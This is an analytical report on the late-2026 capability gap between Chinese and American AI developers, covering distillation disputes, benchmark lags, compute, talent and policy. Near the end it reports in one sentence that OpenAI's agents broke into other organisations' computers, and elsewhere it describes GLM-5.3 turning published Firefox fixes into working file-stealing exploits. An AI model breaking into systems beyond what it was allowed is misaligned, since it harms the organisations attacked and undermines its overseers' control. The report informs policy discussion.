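The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately adding OpenAI's answers to V3's first-stage training data. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

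Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a fuller reply, accusing the United States of double standards. It says that American academics trained Vicuna and similar models on OpenAI's outputs without anyone calling it theft, and that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor example is weaker because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use. The article also says that Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books. Anthropic settled the authors' lawsuit for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, according to Fortune (2026).

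None of this shows whether distillation works. The Fudan article argues that distillation cannot replace original research, and points to DeepSeek's more efficient designs for a model's attention mechanism, which text from Claude could not have supplied. Fudan, a Chinese university, wants to defend the country's AI industry, but its article also concedes that American restrictions are likely to raise the cost of the later stages of training and leave a shortage of good synthetic data.

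*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), a study by researchers mostly at Chinese institutions, suggests that the practice was already common on both sides. The study checked whether models misidentified themselves or gave answers similar to those of other models. Most well-known models showed strong signs of distillation, but Claude, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Doubao did not. Similar answers are weak evidence, though, because two developers may have trained on the same web pages.

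### If the teachers became unavailable

Test scores cannot show how much Chinese developers depend on American models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, an American think-tank that favours stronger protection, concedes that the scores do not separate a company's own progress from gains due to distillation. It would be more informative to see what happened to these developers if they lost access to the American models.

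Anthropic has provided a small part of such a test by keeping its Mythos models from the general public. It has seen no attempt to distil them. Yet *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Z.ai had therefore come close to matching Mythos in this area, apparently without collecting its outputs. But Anthropic also says that Z.ai had trained for hacking on another American company's best model and used Claude to grade the answers, so it still relied on American models.

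The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, predicts that losing access to American models would set those laboratories back only temporarily. American developers buy worked examples from companies that pay experts to write them. China has no comparable industry, and one team that tried local suppliers found the quality poor. Distillation is a cheap substitute, but building such an industry would be much easier than building an EUV machine. The author also thought that developers inside large technology companies needed distillation less, because they had data from their other businesses. That argument looks weaker now that Anthropic has attributed by far the largest distillation campaign to Alibaba.

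American companies are unlikely to stop selling access to their models altogether, so they are trying to make the outputs less useful to rivals. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and the government agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. A follower can catch altered answers in mathematics or programming by running a check. It would need experts to catch them in law or creative writing, two of the areas in which the agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned in September it would take countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

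## How far behind followers are in late 2026, and what they must supply themselves

With distillation, Chinese developers still trail the American companies whose models they learn from. In 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about six weeks to ten months behind the best commercially available models, depending on the test.

Testers usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This only roughly compares followers with leaders, because some followers also keep their weights private. Meta released a closed model in April 2026, and Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving toward closed models too. If the best followers all stopped publishing weights, open-weight models would lag further behind closed ones even if no follower had fallen further behind the leaders.

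### Why the measurements disagree

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single rating, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on each test follows a curve of the form

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, so a model can get a rating without taking every test. If a test had a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model rated 150 would score 50 per cent on it and a model rated 158 would score 69 per cent.

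In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of eight points and four months behind since January. In October 2025 it had put the gap at seven points and three months.

Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A follower's lag in months can be much shorter than that, because the best score jumps when a new model is released. Suppose the leaders release a model rated 150 in August and one rated 158 the following April. A follower that reaches 151 in May is only one month behind, because no closed model passed 151 until April, but it is still seven points below the best. A lag of four months therefore does not mean that the follower will match today's best model in four months.

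A separate comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives lags for individual subjects. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

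| What the tests cover | Date | Lag in months | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General capability (ECI) | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 | 17-benchmark comparison |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 | 17-benchmark comparison |
| Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly, from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
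| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| General capability (Artificial Analysis) | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |

The longest lags come from private tests, whose questions the testers try to keep secret. Developers can train on a public test's questions or similar ones, and a follower that wants attention has a strong incentive to do so. But the lags measured on private tests may be somewhat too long. To keep their questions away from Chinese developers, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faulty settings can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics test, which may have helped the leaders.

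The leading closed models double the length of task they can handle every 5.5 months, so over the 4.4-month lag that Mozilla reports, that length grows by a factor of 1.74 (2^(4.4/5.5)). When a closed model can do half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, an open-weight model can do half of those that take about seven. The lag hardly matters to an office whose tasks all take an hour or two.

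### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. By Moonshot's own figures, it beat Anthropic's seven-week-old Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12.

The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tests covered vision or agent work. None covered hacking, biology or chemistry, and few involved difficult mathematics. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index, but scaling01 calculated a provisional ECI of 155.5 for K3, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. K3 also did worse on the mathematics test FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

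The two indexes disagree largely because agent work and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 was good at both. scaling01 thinks that index measures everyday usefulness. If so, Moonshot had nearly caught up in the work that most customers pay for but was still several months behind in general ability. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind on a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparing models over time. He dates K3 from when its weights became public.

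Moonshot published the weights of its next model, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. By Raschka's measure it matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 93 days by 3 December. A follower that published a model every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, would be 109 days behind on average (64 + 90 ÷ 2). According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot had already released the model on 23 October, which would make the initial lag 52 days.

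The Next Web also reports that Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, so part of a lag in cybersecurity can be deliberate.

On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on ECI, five points more than the previous best, GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it later that month. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*, October). If K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on ECI too, it was eight points behind the frontier within a week of its weights being published, the same gap as in the spring. K3's results suggest that K3.1 Pro's ECI may be lower than 166.

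### Models the public cannot use

All these lags are counted from a leading company's release of a model, and would be longer if counted from when its own staff first had access. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access on 7 April and never sold the model to the public. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, close to the 160 of Fable 5, which went on sale on 9 June. K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, so it has probably reached the level of Mythos Preview as well.

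| Start of the count | Months until K3.1 Pro's weights |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's staff get Mythos Preview, 24 February | 8.3 |
| Selected organisations get Mythos Preview, 7 April | 6.9 |
| The public gets Fable 5, 9 June | 4.9 |

These figures are upper limits, because another open-weight model may have reached this level before K3.1 Pro. They are a little unfair to Moonshot, whose staff must also have had K3.1 Pro before its release. Still, the first row is probably the most relevant to a race in AI research, since Anthropic could use Mythos Preview in its own work from February.

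scaling01 suspected that K3 seemed to have caught up only because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models while they waited to learn what the law would allow. The jump from Fable 5's 160 in June to Fable 5.2's 174 in November fits this suspicion, although the companies may have made much of that progress after July.

### A tenth of the compute

Compute is the hardest thing for a follower to replace. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one but thinks a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a leading Chinese one. The comparison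 with MiniMax and Z.ai may therefore understate the compute available to the strongest Chinese developers.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a follower can train a similar model with far less compute in the final training run. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower on ECI. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 86 times as much as K2.5 and scored slightly below it. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. Some of the saving comes from methods that improved in the meantime, which leaders can use as well.

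Experiments are harder to avoid. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai both use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would not need to do this if they could work out the leaders' methods from the finished models. They can see from the leaders' successes what is worth trying, but they still have to test which version works with their own data and chips. Epoch AI adds that even a follower who learned a complete method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

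Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5, because researchers cannot do all their work in parallel. A follower working alone at that disadvantage would make a little over six months' progress in a year and fall nearly six months further behind. The measured lags have grown much more slowly. If Parrack's estimate is roughly right, Chinese developers must be getting nearly half of their progress from other sources, such as published research, distillation, cleverer methods or knowing what the leaders have achieved. Nobody has measured these contributions separately.

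Some Chinese developers have their own ideas. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had developed a form of attention that needs less computing and memory, and that Z.ai had adopted it. Moonshot has another design for handling very long texts efficiently. But these companies publish their methods, so the leaders can use them too. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold when an improvement helps both sides equally.

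Chinese chips will not close the gap soon, mainly because China cannot yet make advanced lithography machines. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

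Smuggling has therefore mattered a great deal. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is over five times the power available for AI at Horinger, and Nvidia's chips do more computing per watt.

Plenty of compute does not guarantee success either. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, nearly three times K3.1 Pro's lag. Amazon may have devoted only a small part of its compute to Ergo.

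### Researchers who change employers

A company can learn which of a rival's experiments failed by hiring the rival's researchers. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 and released their first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4. Researchers have also moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist.

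Meta comes closest to a test of what hiring can achieve. After Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, Meta recruited heavily from its rivals for a new laboratory. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which had an ECI of 155.1, about two months after Anthropic and OpenAI first reached that level. But Meta also had enough money and chips to use what its recruits knew, and Tencent may not.

Movement of staff between companies favours the leaders overall. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI writes that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that they come for the compute and the colleagues as well as the pay. Chinese lithography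 firms have attracted experienced engineers with large bonuses, but Chinese AI companies cannot offer researchers more chips than American laboratories have.

### Practice and users

Distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning, so a follower must also build its own system for reinforcement learning. To train a model for agent work, the follower needs many practice tasks, such as faulty programs to repair, and a way to judge each result.

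Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users. Developers of open-weight models see little of this feedback because many users run the models on their own machines.

### Copying software with AI

AI has made some kinds of copying much easier. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026) reports that hobbyists have been using it to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. On 15 October decomp.dev, a website for such projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

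TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that this work suits AI because a computer can check each attempt against the original. The AI proposes source code for a small part of the game, turns it into machine code and compares the result with the same part of the finished program. If they are identical, that part is done. If not, the AI can use the differences to see where to look and try again at once. Copiers have rarely had so good a test. Tupolev's engineers, for example, could match a part's weight and shape and still not know whether it was identical inside.

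404 Media also reports AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that mostly work. Copies that only have to behave like the original typically have some faults, because no one can try every combination of commands and files.

AI can also work out a security flaw by studying its fix, which software developers often publish before it reaches their users. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 did this with the Firefox browser. It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, and succeeded against six recent versions for about $1,000 each. Here too the model could tell whether an attempt had worked, by whether it got the file. It failed to do the same with Chrome.

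A developer trying to copy Fable 5.2 has no such check. It doesn't have Fable 5.2's weights to compare with its own, and comparing answers is unreliable because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It can compare test scores, but two models with the same score may fail on different questions, and K3 matched the leaders on one set of tests while trailing them on another. The developer also can't tell from a low score whether the fault lies in the data, the design or one of the stages of training, and each serious attempt to find out uses a lot of compute.

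Having the weights would not fully solve this. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro cannot confirm a guess about how Moonshot trained it by repeating the training and comparing the files, because small random differences during training lead to different weights even if the method is the same.

AI can still help with the parts of the job where results can be checked. One is writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A developer can easily measure whether a new kernel gives the right numbers and runs faster. scaling01 rates K3 level with Fable 5 at writing kernels, so K3 can help Moonshot, its developer, get more from its limited supply of chips.

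### Whether the lag will grow

Several trends point to a longer lag. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI expects American companies' new data centres to widen the gap in compute in the near term and thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". AI could also lengthen the lag, since a company with more chips can use more copies of a better model for its research.

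American policy also became stricter in November 2026. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes simultaneous moves against smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation. Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from between three and six. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the possible lag. The new measures will take time to have an effect, because the chips already in China will go on working.

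Other trends suggest that the followers will catch up. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, finds that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. scaling01's trend lines for leaders and followers cross in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never cross on ECI. Artificial Analysis's index cannot rise above 100, so the leaders' progress may appear to slow as they approach that limit.

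Such extrapolations are fragile. Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend between open and closed models and forecast a frontier open-weight model for 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The trends also come from a period when Chinese developers could use smuggled chips, rented chips and Claude's outputs. If the American measures against all three succeed, the lag seems more likely to grow than shrink in 2027. If smugglers and resellers find new routes, as they have before, it may stay about the same.

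The leaders might also slow down on purpose. After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Parrack argues that the United States could do this and stay ahead because it leads by years in compute, though by only a few months in research.

Followers could catch up suddenly through theft. Parrack warns that the American lead is largely an illusion if China can steal a model's weights or the methods behind it, and that the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government. A follower with stolen weights would still need chips to run the model. American companies have nine times as much compute, so they could run about nine times as many copies.
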